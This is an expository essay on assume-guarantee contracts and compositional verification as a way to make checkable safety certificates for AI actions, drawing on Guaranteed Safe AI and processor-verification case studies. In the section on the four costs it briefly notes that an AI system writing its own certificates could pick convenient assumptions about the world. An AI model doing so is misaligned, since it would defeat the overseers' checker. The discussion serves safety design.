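# Assume-guarantee contracts as a way to make safety certificates for AI actions cheap to check

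## Action certificates and the idea of checking them in parts

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a method of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. An engineer analyses the system one part at a time rather than all at once, writes down what each part needs from its surroundings and what it delivers in return, proves each of these statements separately, and then checks that they fit together. Computer scientists developed the method in the early 1980s for programs that run side by side, and engineers have since used it on hardware and safety-critical control software.

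Some proposals for safe artificial intelligence would put the method to a new use by requiring an AI system to submit an action certificate with each action or plan. The certificate is checkable evidence that the action or plan satisfies a safety specification according to a mathematical model of the world. A small, trusted program checks the certificate and lets the action go ahead if the check succeeds. Otherwise, the program blocks the action or switches to a safer fallback. Nobody then has to trust the AI system or understand how it arrived at its plan.

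Action certificates are hard to check because a model of the world detailed enough to cover what a capable system might do is probably far too large to analyse whole. Splitting the model into components may make the work manageable, or it may only move the work somewhere people are less likely to look for it.

### What a certificate consists of

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the reference point for such proposals. It defines a "guaranteed safe" AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. Three components together produce this guarantee. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable proof, or a weaker quantitative assurance, that the system satisfies the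 specification relative to the world model.

A reasonable safety specification for an assistant that pays household bills is that no more than £500 leaves the account in a day. Without a world model, a proof could establish only facts about the assistant's output, such as how many payment orders it sends. The householder cares about the account balance, which depends on what the bank does with those orders, so the proof needs a model of the bank. That model can leave out anything that doesn't bear on the specification, such as the bank's branches and mortgage business.

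The definition adds the condition that the world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overapproximate them conservatively. A conservative model allows at least everything the real component can do, so any proof about the model also holds for the real component. The drawback is that the model may also contain disasters that could never happen, and the checker will raise false alarms and reject safe actions because of them.

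For uncertainty that comes without probabilities, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend nondeterminism, which means that the model contains a set of possible behaviours and the proof has to cover every one. They suggest treating humans this way because an accurate, readable model of human behaviour seems out of reach. The bank in the bill-paying example can be modelled the same way. For each order, it debits some amount between nothing and £100, and the proof has to hold for every amount in that range.

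The strength of the result depends on the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for a person to read and check), with ad hoc testing at level 1. They want level 8 or above for strong guarantees. Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including a formal proof that the probability is zero.

The probability of violating the specification is zero only relative to the world model. In the paper's simple account, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step and the proof covers n steps, the specification holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a thousand-step proof guarantees only a 37% probability. Guaranteeing 99% over the same number of steps requires an error rate of about one in a hundred thousand. Long plans therefore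 need a very accurate model, even when the proof is flawless.

The 2024 definition concerns whole AI systems, but according to the same paper, the verifier can equally well establish the safety of a single output, and the approach does not depend on how the underlying system was built. An action certificate is this narrower version, applied to one output. The effort of checking matters most here because the check has to run again for every new plan, often while an action is waiting on the result.

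### Checking a proof and exploring a model

A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A proof checker reads the lines in order and confirms each step, so its running time grows with the length of the proof rather than with the difficulty of finding it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise, and point out that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. People can inspect a program of that size thoroughly. Any AI system can then search for the proof, including one that nobody trusts, because a bad proof fails the check.

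The most common kind of proof about behaviour over time uses an inductive invariant. This is a set of states that contains the starting state, contains no unsafe state, and cannot be left by any step of the system. Finding such a set proves that the system always stays safe. Suppose that the assistant sends at most five orders a day and that the bank debits at most £100 for each. Let n be the number of orders sent so far today. The invariant is that n is at most 5 and the total debited is at most £100 × n. It holds at the start of the day, when both numbers are zero. Each order raises n by one and the total by at most £100, and the assistant stops at n = 5, so the invariant continues to hold. This proves that the day's total never exceeds £500, without enumerating the possible days.

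Checking a certificate can still take a lot of computation when the model is large. The proof must show that no step from any state in the set leads out of the set. It is short if a short formula captures the reason. But if the reason depends on detailed interactions among many parts, the proof may be a list of cases as large as the model itself, and checking it takes about as much computation as exploring the model.

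The size of that exploration is the classic problem of the field. *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design* (Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger, 2014) says that testing finds bugs but cannot guarantee their absence, while formal verification can guarantee it but runs into "combinatorial state explosion". For example, if one component has 100 possible states, two such components can have up to 100 × 100 = 10,000 joint states, and ten can have up to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰. A computer that examined a billion states a second would need about 3,200 years to check them all, and an eleventh component would make that 100 times longer.

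These figures are upper limits. Many joint states may be unreachable, and good tools can process huge sets of similar states in one operation. But the worst case grows exponentially with the number of components, and the parts of a real environment rarely have as few as 100 states.

Now suppose someone checks each component separately and summarizes everything around it in 10 states. Each local check covers 100 × 10 = 1,000 states, so all ten cover 10,000, and the same computer finishes in ten microseconds. In this example, splitting the check reduces the work by a factor of 10¹⁶.

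The local checks are useful only if each summary allows everything that the other nine components can really do together. The obvious way to establish this is to compare each summary with the joint behaviour of those nine components. They have up to 10¹⁸ joint states, and the comparison has to be done ten times, so the total work is still a tenth of the monolithic check. The saving is substantial only if the summaries can also be justified in parts. To do this, each component gets a short description of its own behaviour, a local check confirms that description, and the descriptions of a component's neighbours then serve as the summary of its surroundings.

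Dalrymple and colleagues call compositional reasoning a "crucial principle" for the verifier. It breaks the top-level proof obligation into obligations on individual components, which formal verification then handles. They suggest that the world model could also be compositional, with approximate models serving as modules of one another, much as physics builds its account of fluids on molecules and of molecules on atoms. They also note that many AI components have no formal specification of their own. It is unclear, for example, exactly what an image classifier should guarantee. Engineers would therefore need "compositional verification without compositional specifications". One answer they cite is to have software infer the decomposition and the contracts between components.

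More than one group of researchers is interested in this direction, but it is not yet a finished technique. In *Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) reported the research priorities that emerged from a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. They list compositional verification, which involves building systems from smaller verified components from the hardware upward, among the routes to safety by design. They also say that current methods cannot yet give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier AI systems.

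### Contracts

The short descriptions that allow a check to be split into parts are called contracts, and they predate any plan to apply them to AI. Floyd-Hoare logic, the starting point for much of program verification, attaches a precondition and a postcondition to each piece of a program that runs from top to bottom. This method fails when several programs run at the same time and interfere with one another partway through. In 1981 Jayadev Misra and K. Mani Chandy published proof rules for networks of processes that exchange messages. Two years later Cliff Jones introduced rely and guarantee conditions for programs that share variables. The rely condition describes the interference a program has to tolerate, and the guarantee condition limits the interference it may cause. In 1985 Amir Pnueli extended the pattern to temporal logic, which expresses statements about what always or eventually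 happens.

Industry turned to contracts because carmakers and aircraft manufacturers buy subsystems from many suppliers and find out late that the pieces do not work together. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, cite a 2008 survey in which 63% of integration, test and verification tasks in the automotive sector ran late. They write that a recurrent cause of failure is that the customer never fully described the conditions under which the part would operate. Their monograph sets out what any theory of contracts must define, including which implementations and environments conform to a contract, when one contract may replace another, and how subsystem contracts combine into a contract for the whole system.

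The simplest such theory works with sets. Let a behaviour be one complete record of what happens to all the relevant variables over time, and treat a component as the set of behaviours it permits. To run two components together is then to take the intersection of their sets, because a joint behaviour has to be one that both permit. A contract is a pair C = (A, G), where the assumption A and the guarantee G are themselves sets of behaviours. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2015), in *Contract Theories*, a lecture by the monograph's lead author, give the two basic conditions:

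- an environment E is legal for C if E ⊆ A;
- a component M implements C if A ∩ M ⊆ G.

In words, the component has to deliver G whenever its surroundings keep to A, and it owes nothing otherwise. Since behaviours outside A do not count against the component, one may as well add all of them to G. This gives the "saturated" form of the contract, which has the same implementations and which the formulas below require. (Contracts with probabilities attached need further machinery.)

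Refinement is the relation that allows one contract to stand in for another. For saturated contracts, C′ refines C, written C′ ≼ C, when

A′ ⊇ A and G′ ⊆ G.

A contract that refines another has a weaker assumption, so it tolerates more environments, and a stronger guarantee, so it permits fewer behaviours. For example, a contract that requires a bank to cap each debit at £80, whatever the currency of the order, refines one that requires a £100 cap only when the order is in sterling. Anything that worked with the old contract works with the new one. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) calls the same relation dominance and uses "promises" for guarantees. How easily a machine can check refinement depends on how easily it can check that one set lies inside another, and *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) states that refinement is decidable if and only if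 set inclusion is.

Composition turns the contracts of two components into a contract for the pair:

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

where ¬ stands for all behaviours outside a set. The guarantee is what one would expect, since both components deliver what they owe. The assumption takes more thought. It would be wasteful to demand A₁ ∩ A₂ from the outside world, because part of what the first component needs may come from the second. The right assumption is the largest set A for which A ∩ G₂ ⊆ A₁ and A ∩ G₁ ⊆ A₂: the outside world together with the second component has to satisfy the first, and the other way round. For saturated contracts this works out to the formula above. The extra term, ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), contains behaviours that cannot occur while both components honour their contracts, so there is no reason to ask the environment to exclude them.

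The basic rule of assume-guarantee reasoning follows from these definitions. If M₁ guarantees P under assumption A, and M₂ guarantees A unconditionally, then M₁ and M₂ together guarantee P.

To see why, let M₁ be the bill-paying assistant, M₂ the bank, A the statement that no order ever leads to a debit of more than £100, and P the statement that at most £500 leaves the account in a day. The assistant sends at most five orders a day. This limit alone does not guarantee P, since five orders of £1,000 would violate it, but together with A it does, by the invariant above. The bank enforces the £100 cap on every order, whoever sends it and however often, so it guarantees A unconditionally. Any day that can occur when the two run together is one that both permit. A holds on that day because the bank permits it, and P then holds because the assistant permits it too. In symbols, M₂ ⊆ A and M₁ ∩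 A ⊆ P, so M₁ ∩ M₂ ⊆ M₁ ∩ A ⊆ P.

The composition formula gives the same answer. The assistant's contract is (A, P), or (A, P ∪ ¬A) once saturated. The bank's contract has the set of all behaviours as its assumption and A as its guarantee. The composed guarantee is P ∩ A, and the composed assumption is the set of all behaviours. Within the model, the pair assumes nothing about the rest of the world, because the bank guarantees the only thing the assistant assumed.

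The rule lets us check the assistant without looking inside the bank. A real bank's software has an enormous number of states, and the assistant's check replaces them all with "some amount up to £100 per order". Somebody still has to prove that the bank's software enforces the cap, but that proof doesn't involve household bills, and the same proof works for every customer.

Contracts can fail to guarantee safety when they depend on each other in a circle. In the example, the assistant relies on the bank and the bank relies on nobody. Suppose instead that the bank enforces its cap only on days with at most five orders, and that the assistant keeps to five orders only as long as the bank enforces the cap. A day with fifty orders of £1,000 then breaks neither contract, because each side's assumption has failed. Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026), in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal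 Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, prove a general result for set-based contracts of this sort. In their setting, each member of a network has a requirement on its own behaviour and makes assumptions about its neighbours, and the designer groups the members into subsystems. The local contracts ensure all the requirements if and only if two conditions hold. First, any behaviour that meets a member's requirement must also satisfy what others assume about that member. Second, the dependencies between subsystems must not form a cycle, where one subsystem depends on another if the second can violate the first's assumption. Sound rules for circular dependence do exist, and processor designers use them, but they need an additional argument about the order of events in time.

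With more than two components, the engineer works from the top down, starting from a contract C for the whole system, proposing contracts C₁, C₂ and so on for the parts, and verifying that their composition refines C. The parts can then be refined separately. The 2014 paper by Benveniste and colleagues proves that if two contracts are compatible, meaning that at least one environment suits the pair, then refining each separately yields contracts that are still compatible and whose composition refines the original one. This is perhaps the most attractive feature of the approach for action certificates. If the bank replaces its software, only the bank's proof needs redoing. If the assistant proposes a new plan, the existing proofs about the bank, the card network and the supplier's billing system still hold.

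### The four costs

Whether all this makes certificates cheap depends on what one counts. A paper that reports a fast check of one component has reported one number out of four, and the cases below, from processor designs to AI agents loose on the open internet, look very different depending on which number one reads. The four costs are:

1. checking each component against its own contract;
2. checking that the contracts fit together and imply the overall specification;
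3. finding the decomposition and the assumptions in the first place;
4. showing that the assumptions hold in the world.

The first cost is where the spectacular savings occur, as in the drop from 10²⁰ states to 10,000.

The second is often small, but not always. Benveniste and colleagues argue that composing contracts does not usually cause state explosion, because contracts are deliberately abstract and subsystems are few. Both conditions are necessary. Ten contracts with three states each combine into at most 59,049 joint states, which a computer can easily check. Ten contracts with ten states each combine into as many as 10 billion, and a hundred contracts can cause state explosion even with only two states each. A world model of a supply chain or a city will have many subsystems, so state explosion is a risk unless its builders arrange them in layers or each subsystem interacts with only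 a few others.

The third difficulty is choosing the assumptions, which largely takes ingenuity. A component cannot meet its guarantee if its assumption about its neighbours is too weak, and the neighbours cannot satisfy the assumption if it is too strong. Some methods automate the choice by designing all the contracts and controllers jointly, but as Kanno and colleagues observe of two such methods, this requires solving one optimisation problem over the behaviours of every subsystem, and solving it again whenever the partition changes. That reintroduces the computation that splitting the system was meant to avoid. The designer must also choose how finely to divide the system. Smaller subsystems take less computation, but each has to treat more of its neighbours' behaviour as unknown disturbance. This makes the results more conservative, so an action certificate would lead to more safe actions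 being refused.

The AI system proposing the action can do the work of choosing the decomposition and the assumptions, and nobody needs to trust it to do this well. If it proposes a clumsy decomposition, or an assumption that no neighbour can discharge, the local checks or the fit check will fail and the action will not happen, though the system will have wasted its own effort and perhaps some of the checker's time.

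The fourth problem is different because no neighbouring component can discharge the assumptions at the edge of the model. In the extreme case, the assumption A is the empty set, so nothing can satisfy it. Every component then implements the contract, and the proof is valid but worthless. More ordinary failures are harder to spot. The bank may add a currency fee on top of the capped amount, or a payment may time out and go through twice. A is then false, and the certificate gives no reason to believe that the total stayed under £500, even though every line of it is correct. An AI system that writes its own certificates could also choose convenient assumptions about the outside world, so someone or something other than the system needs to judge them.

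Contracts help modestly here by making the assumption explicit, so that someone can question it. Benveniste and colleagues regard this as potentially the method's greatest benefit for industry, ahead of any saving in computation. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the assumptions in a world model may hold only part of the time, and want people to be able to audit the relevant parts of the model or monitor them while the system runs. In their example of a self-driving car, monitors check that the car is still in the conditions for which its guarantees were proved, and a backup system with fewer guarantees takes over if it is not. This approach requires time to react and a safe fallback, and neither is available once a bank transfer has left the account.

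## Processor and cache verification

The parts of a processor depend on one another in circles. An arithmetic unit delivers correct results only if it receives correct operands, and many of those operands are results it delivered earlier. The basic rule of assume-guarantee reasoning requires one component that keeps its guarantee unconditionally, so it does not apply here. Hardware engineers instead use circular reasoning rules, which are proof rules that allow components' guarantees to depend on one another, and have verified designs far too large to check as a whole.

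### Circular arguments and the order of events

The obvious rule for a circle is unsound. It runs: if M₁ guarantees P₁ on the assumption P₂, and M₂ guarantees P₂ on the assumption P₁, then M₁ and M₂ together guarantee both. A circuit of two lines refutes it. Let x(t) and y(t) be the signals on two wires at clock tick t:

x(t) = y(t)

y(t) = x(t)

Suppose we want to prove that both wires always carry 0. The first line makes x always 0 if y is always 0, and the second makes y always 0 if x is always 0. The rule concludes that both wires always carry 0, but the circuit also allows both to carry 1 forever. Maier (2003), in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete*, gives an even simpler counterexample, in which both components permit every behaviour and both guarantees are the same statement P. Each component trivially guarantees P on the assumption P, but the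 two together do not guarantee P.

Now give the first wire a starting value and a delay of one tick:

x(0) = 0, and x(t) = y(t − 1) for t > 0

y(t) = x(t)

The first line makes x equal to 0 at tick 0. The second then makes y equal to 0 at tick 0, the first makes x equal to 0 at tick 1, and so on. Each wire still depends on the other, but each step of the argument depends only on earlier steps, and the conclusion is true.

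Kenneth McMillan, a researcher at the chip-design software company Cadence, built a rule for hardware on this pattern. For two statements, the rule that McMillan (1998), in *Verification of an Implementation of Tomasulo's Algorithm by Compositional Model Checking*, sets out is:

- if P₁ holds up to tick t − 1, then P₂ holds up to tick t;
- if P₂ holds up to tick t, then P₁ holds up to tick t;
- therefore P₁ and P₂ hold at every tick.

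The first two lines are premises, and a program can check each of them against a single component. The first premise needs no assumption at tick 0, so P₂ holds at tick 0. The second premise then gives P₁ at tick 0, the first gives P₂ at tick 1, and by induction both properties hold at every tick. The faulty circuit does not satisfy the first premise. If P₂ is "x is 0" and P₁ is "y is 0", that premise requires x to be 0 now whenever y was 0 at every earlier tick, but without a delay the past values of y do not determine x.

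A real proof has many statements, called lemmas, and the general rule ranks them. The proof of a lemma at tick t may use lower-ranked lemmas up to tick t, but it may use the lemma itself and all the remaining lemmas only up to tick t − 1. To see that this is sound, suppose some lemma fails, and take the lowest-ranked lemma that fails at the earliest tick with a failure. Everything its proof relied on was true, so the lemma holds, which is a contradiction. In a circuit, the ranking follows the wiring, and McMillan's tool, SMV, computes most of it automatically. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport had published a similar rule in 1993 for processes that take turns. McMillan's version also covers clocked hardware, in which a signal can pass through several gates within one tick.

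The rule covers only what verification engineers call safety properties, which state that something bad never happens. It does not cover liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens. McMillan points out that a processor that always stalls would satisfy his specification. A bill-paying assistant that never pays a bill would also satisfy the £500 limit. A year later, McMillan extended circular reasoning to liveness and used the extension to prove that the processor design makes progress.

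### Tomasulo's algorithm

A processor that executes instructions in order wastes time whenever an instruction has to wait for its inputs. Tomasulo's algorithm, which Robert Tomasulo published in 1967, lets later instructions execute while an earlier one waits. Modern processors use it or related techniques.

Suppose one instruction adds registers 2 and 3 and puts the sum in register 1, and the next adds registers 1 and 5. The processor places the first instruction in a waiting slot called a reservation station, say station 7, and writes the tag "7" in register 1 in place of a value. The second instruction goes to station 8, which copies the value of register 5 and the tag 7. The arithmetic pipeline returns the first sum on a shared result bus with the tag 7 attached. Station 8 copies the sum and can then send its instruction to the pipeline. Register 1 also stores the sum, unless a later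 instruction has overwritten the tag. Because the order of execution depends on timing, the design can contain errors that appear only in rare combinations of events.

The specification is a simple machine that executes the same instructions one by one and may stall at any moment. The proof has to show that the simple machine permits everything the fast one does. McMillan first adds a set of records for the purposes of the proof. When an instruction enters a station, the proof writes down the operands and the result that the simple machine computes for it. The hardware never reads these records, so they cannot change its behaviour. He then splits correctness into four kinds of lemma:

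1. If a register holds a value, the value is correct.
2. If a register holds the tag of station j, then the result on record for station j is the correct value of that register.
3. If a station holds an operand value, the value is correct. If station j is still waiting for station k, then the result on record for k is the correct operand for j.
4. If a value returns on the bus with tag j, it equals the result on record for station j.

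Suppose station 8 is waiting for station 7. When the second instruction arrives, register 1 holds the tag 7, and by lemma 2 the result on record for station 7 is the correct value of register 1, which is the operand the second instruction needs. Neither station changes until a value with tag 7 returns on the bus, so the statement stays true while station 8 waits. The engineer gives SMV lemma 2 as an assumption and does not have to write out this argument. SMV checks the rest by model checking, that is, by exploring every reachable state of a finite model, which here contains the details of only the two stations.

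Lemmas 1, 3 and 4 depend on one another in a circle. A result on the bus is correct only if its operands were correct, an operand is correct only if the register or bus it came from was correct, and a register is correct only if the bus was correct. This circularity is harmless because of the order of events. A wrong result would need an earlier wrong operand, which would need a wrong register or an earlier wrong result. Since nothing is wrong at the start, no first error can occur.

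McMillan checked a design with 16 registers, 16 stations, 32-bit data and a single four-stage pipeline that could only add integers. The registers alone can hold 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, combinations of values, so nobody could enumerate the states of the whole design. SMV checked all the lemmas and the outputs in 92 seconds on a 266 MHz Pentium II. Checking each lemma about registers and stations required the details of at most two of them, and SMV let the rest take any values the assumed lemmas allowed. For most lemmas about data, SMV also treated each of the 32 bits separately.

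Symmetry reduced the number of cases to check by a further factor of thousands. The lemma about one station waiting for another has 16 × 16 × 32 = 8,192 instances, one for each pair of stations and each bit. Because the stations are interchangeable in this lemma, and so are the bits, only two cases need checking, one where a station is paired with itself and one where it is paired with a different station. SMV's language enforces the interchangeability by forbidding the design from referring to any particular station by number. Where the design has to break the symmetry, as an adder does when it carries from one bit to the next, the engineer declares this, and SMV stops using the symmetry in any proof that depends on that part.

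The first attempt at the proof failed because the design was wrong. If an instruction arrived exactly when one of its operands was returning on the bus, the operand was lost. McMillan added a bypass to the design and one line to the proof. The 92 seconds are for the corrected version.

He doesn't say how long he worked on the proof, but writes that splitting it into lemmas took substantial human insight. Werner Damm and Amir Pnueli's earlier pencil-and-paper proof of a version of the algorithm inspired his work. His proof text was shorter than the design, though, and each lemma states what one part of the machine is for.

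This first proof covered only a design of one fixed size and ignored interrupts and mispredicted branches. A year later, McMillan removed the size limit in *Verification of Infinite State Systems by Compositional Model Checking*, covering any word length and any number of registers, stations and execution units. In *Microarchitecture Verification by Compositional Model Checking*, Jhala and McMillan (2001) then verified a more complete design with branch prediction, speculative execution, clean handling of exceptions and reordering of memory operations. They found that each new feature added little to the proof and that interactions between features did not make it grow unmanageably. One would hope for the same in proofs about a large world model.

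### Any number of caches

Each core of a multi-core processor keeps copies of recently used data in its own cache. A cache coherence protocol is the set of messages and rules that keeps these copies consistent. In a typical protocol, a cache may hold a piece of data in a shared state, which allows reading, or in an exclusive state, which also allows writing. While one cache holds an exclusive copy, no other cache may hold a copy of that data. A home node tracks the copies and signals caches when to give them up.

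Engineers in industry used to check a model of the protocol with three or four caches and trust that larger systems would behave alike. Chou, Mannava and Park (2004), in *A Simple Method for Parameterized Verification of Cache Coherence Protocols*, wanted a proof for any number. The three worked at Intel and tested their method on two protocols: a small one that Steven German had devised as a challenge problem, and the larger FLASH protocol. Their counts of reachable states, after removing duplicates that differ only by swapping caches, show how quickly the direct approach runs out:

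| Caching nodes | German protocol | FLASH protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 852 | 6,336 |
| 3 | 5,235 | 1,083,603 |
| 4 | 28,088 | 67,540,392 |

They judged that exhaustive checking of FLASH might just be feasible with five nodes but certainly not with six. No amount of computing power could check every possible number of nodes one by one.

The method keeps the home node and two ordinary caches in full detail and replaces all the other caches with a single abstract participant called "Other", whose state is not tracked. When a protocol rule lets a cache act only if its own state meets some condition, Other may act regardless. When Other sends data, the content is unknown. Other is therefore a conservative model of the caches it replaces, and it permits many things that no real cache would do.

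The model checker therefore soon reports a violation that cannot happen. In the German protocol, the first such violation begins when cache 1 obtains an exclusive copy and cache 2 requests a shared one. The home node is about to tell cache 1 to give up its copy when Other acknowledges giving up an exclusive copy that it never had. The home node accepts this message without checking it and grants cache 2 a shared copy while cache 1 still holds the exclusive one.

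A person reads this trace and writes down the fact that rules it out: if the home node is ready to accept such an acknowledgement from one cache, then no other cache has an exclusive copy or is about to receive one. Chou and colleagues call such a fact a non-interference lemma. The person adds it both as a condition on what Other may do and as a property that the model checker has to prove. This process repeats until a run produces no false alarm. The German protocol took six rounds and ended with two lemmas. The first two rounds proved that exclusive copies are exclusive, and the other four proved that every cache holds the latest data.

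The method uses each lemma to restrict Other and then proves the same lemma in the restricted model. Induction over time makes this sound, despite its resemblance to the unsound circular rule. Suppose that up to now, for every pair of caches, the real system's state has always matched some reachable state of the abstract model. The model checker has shown that the lemmas hold in all those reachable states, so they hold in the real system now. Any step a third cache takes next therefore satisfies the restrictions on Other, so the step is possible in the abstract model and the real system still matches the model afterwards. Because the caches are interchangeable, one abstract model covers every pair. Two caches are enough because no property, lemma or rule in the German protocol refers to more than two at a time.

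If a lemma is false, at least one of the checks on the abstract model fails, so a false lemma cannot lead to a false proof. An untrusted AI system could therefore supply the lemmas, just as it could propose the assumptions in a contract. Building the abstract model requires more trust, because a mistake there could hide real behaviour. Chou and colleagues built the model and did the last steps of the proof by hand, and recommended automating both.

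FLASH needed five lemmas and three nodes in the abstract model. The work took about three days: one to translate an existing model, half a day to remove translation errors, half a day to build the abstraction, and one to find the lemmas and finish. Seungjoon Park and David Dill's earlier proof of FLASH, which used a theorem prover and a full inductive invariant, took roughly two weeks. The five lemmas are far from a full inductive invariant, but they are enough because the model checker establishes the rest by exploring states. The abstract model has 21,411,411 reachable states, about twenty times as many as FLASH with three real nodes. Abstraction is therefore not worthwhile for a small system alone, but it is useful because the same 21 million states cover systems of every size.

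### Lemmas from design documents

*Going with the Flow* (2008) described finding the lemmas as the labour-intensive part and proposed taking most of them from message flows, the diagrams that protocol designers already draw of the messages in a transaction. In the flow for a shared copy, a cache sends a request, the home node receives it and sends a grant, and the cache receives the grant. Each arrow yields a lemma. For example, if the home node can send a grant to cache i, it must already have received a request from cache i. The proof adds variables that record each transaction's progress so that the model checker can test these lemmas.

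In *Protocol Verification using Flows*, Talupur, O'Leary and Tuttle (2009) applied this to the cache protocol of Larrabee, a many-core processor Intel was then developing. The protocol had 50 message types and 70 true-or-false state variables, while FLASH has 16 and 10. About 15 flows from the design documents produced 36 lemmas, of which 25 concerned the order of events within a flow and 11 stated that certain transactions exclude each other. They had to write only five more lemmas by hand, compared with 25 for an earlier Intel protocol they had verified without flows. The model checker ran for five and a half hours. They give no total for human effort because they were developing the method while doing the proof.

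The diagrams did not have to be correct, because the model checker tests every lemma derived from them and so catches wrong or incomplete flows. Talupur and colleagues report that this check of the diagrams impressed the processor's architects more than the proof of coherence did.

Adding flows sometimes made checking harder. Some transactions can run many times at once, and for these, Other could set the extra variables to every combination of half-finished transactions, which brought back the state explosion. The engineers had not expected this, because the version without Other did not have the problem. They kept only flows that can have one active instance at a time. Extra information in a proof can thus make checking take more computation, so an AI system that attaches every true statement available to it to a certificate may make the certificate harder to check.

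### A limit on circular rules

In each of these proofs somebody had to supply extra lemmas. Maier proved that no rule can make such lemmas unnecessary, so an engineer cannot just write down the guarantees, check each component alone and always get the right answer.

Maier's theorem concerns circular rules with a side condition, an extra test that must succeed before the conclusion can be drawn. The requirement that one wire has a delay is an example. A rule is sound if it never leads to a false conclusion. It is complete if the side condition succeeds whenever the premises and the conclusion are all true. It is compositional if neither the premises nor the side condition require looking at both components together. The side condition may combine, in any way, the results of any finite number of tests, each on a single component. The theorem states that a circular rule cannot have all three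 properties if the range of possible behaviours is rich enough, which it is for practically any system of interest.

The proof uses an endless list of possible faults and, for each fault, a component that permits only fault-free behaviour and that one fault. When two of these components run together, only behaviour that both permit can occur, so the pair is free of faults only if the two components have different faults. Let both guarantees be "no fault occurs". The premises of the circular rule then hold for every pair, since each component guarantees the absence of faults if one assumes the absence of faults. A sound and complete rule has to accept every pair with different faults and reject every pair with the same fault. Suppose the side condition consists of ten yes-or-no questions about each component. Only 1,024 patterns of answers are possible, so among 1,025 components at least two,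 say A and B, must give the same pattern as the first component of a pair. The side condition therefore gives the same result for A paired with B as for B paired with B, although the rule has to accept the first pair and reject the second. The same argument applies to any finite number of questions, because the list of faults is endless.

The theorem does not invalidate the rules of McMillan and of Chou and colleagues, which are sound and compositional but incomplete. Some safe systems cannot be proved safe from the guarantees alone, as the engineer first wrote them. Maier also found a rule that is both sound and complete, but it requires examining the components together, which defeats the purpose of splitting the system.

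The usual solution is to strengthen the guarantees with additional statements. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) give a circular rule that is sound and also complete in a different sense, namely that if the conclusion is true, some set of additional statements makes the proof work. These statements need to mention only the interface between the components. In the example with the faults, it would be enough for a component to state which fault it permits. Maier comments that rules of this type make the systems under analysis smaller but the proof harder to find. A cleverer rule therefore cannot remove the work of finding the assumptions, and the next section covers software that attempts it.

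### The Core i7 execution cluster

*Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes the largest of these efforts, the verification of Intel's Core i7 processor. Each core consists of four large blocks called clusters, and the source code for a cluster usually runs to a few hundred thousand lines. The execution cluster does the computing for all of the more than 2,700 microinstructions, the elementary operations into which the processor translates a program. Intel normally tests each cluster with many random inputs, but for the execution cluster it dropped that kind of testing and relied mainly on proof. Engineers still ran simulations early in the design. Testing could hardly have been exhaustive, because one instruction with two 80-bit operands has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs.

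The team verified each microinstruction separately. A typical proof shows that the cluster writes back the result the specification requires, given internal assumptions about the cluster's control logic and external assumptions about signals from the rest of the chip. The team proved the internal assumptions using an inductive invariant for the control logic, which had roughly 800 parts. Many of these were needed only because the chip saves power by switching off the clock in idle circuits. This optimisation made the instructions much harder to prove correct, even though it has nothing to do with their results.

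The team checked the external assumptions in simulation rather than proving them. It translated them automatically into small monitoring programs, which ran alongside simulations of the full chip and raised an alarm whenever an assumption failed. Kaivola and colleagues say this was extremely useful and led them to correct many assumptions. It is still much weaker evidence than a proof, because the simulated chip ran at only two or three clock cycles a second, compared with 2.66 billion for the real one, and all simulation before manufacture covered no more than a few minutes of real operation.

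Five to eight people worked on the project at any one time, for a total of about twenty person-years. The team was comparable in size to a testing team for a cluster, though slightly larger. A new processor design typically takes more than 500 engineers two to three years, so the proof took at most about 2% of the total effort. Three bugs in the execution cluster reached the manufactured chip, fewer than in any other cluster, and full-chip testing had caught two more that the proofs missed. Kaivola and colleagues attribute three of the five bugs to wrong specifications, two to proofs that were not finished in time, and none to an unsound proof.

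One of the three bugs that reached the chip is a clear example of contracts failing. The execution cluster correctly followed the protocol for its exchanges with the memory cluster, but the protocol did not produce the behaviour that the processor's architecture requires, and in some cases the processor reported the wrong type of error. Catching this would have required the second check, that the contracts fit together and imply the overall specification, because a proof about one cluster could not have revealed it.

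Intel kept using the approach. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (Kama, 2021) reports that comprehensive formal verification of execution engines had been standard practice in virtually all Intel Core projects over the previous two decades. It also describes reusing the same infrastructure to look for leaks of secret data.

### Where the costs fell

Checking the components took a minute and a half for McMillan's processor and an afternoon for the Larrabee protocol. It was this quick partly because the hardware was already divided into parts. Kaivola and colleagues chose to work on whole clusters because these are the smallest blocks with clean, well-documented interfaces. Symmetry also helped, since checking a few cases was enough to cover thousands of stations and bits, or any number of caches. A city or a company is less cleanly divided and less symmetric, because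 its members differ from one another and influence one another in ways nobody has documented.

Within a single proof, establishing that the parts fit together took almost no work, because the circular rule guarantees it once the lemmas pass. Nobody proved that the clusters fit together, and an error got through there. Digital hardware also suits this method because it moves in clock ticks, which give the phrase "up to the previous tick" an exact meaning. Where quantities act on each other continuously, as voltages in a power grid do, the induction needs a different foundation.

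Most of the human effort went into finding the lemmas. Kaivola and colleagues describe identifying hardware invariants as still something of a black art. Teams needed less effort when documents already contained the answers, as with the message flows, or when they could reuse earlier work. Designers also do this work once for all the chips they sell, whereas an action certificate covers a single plan.

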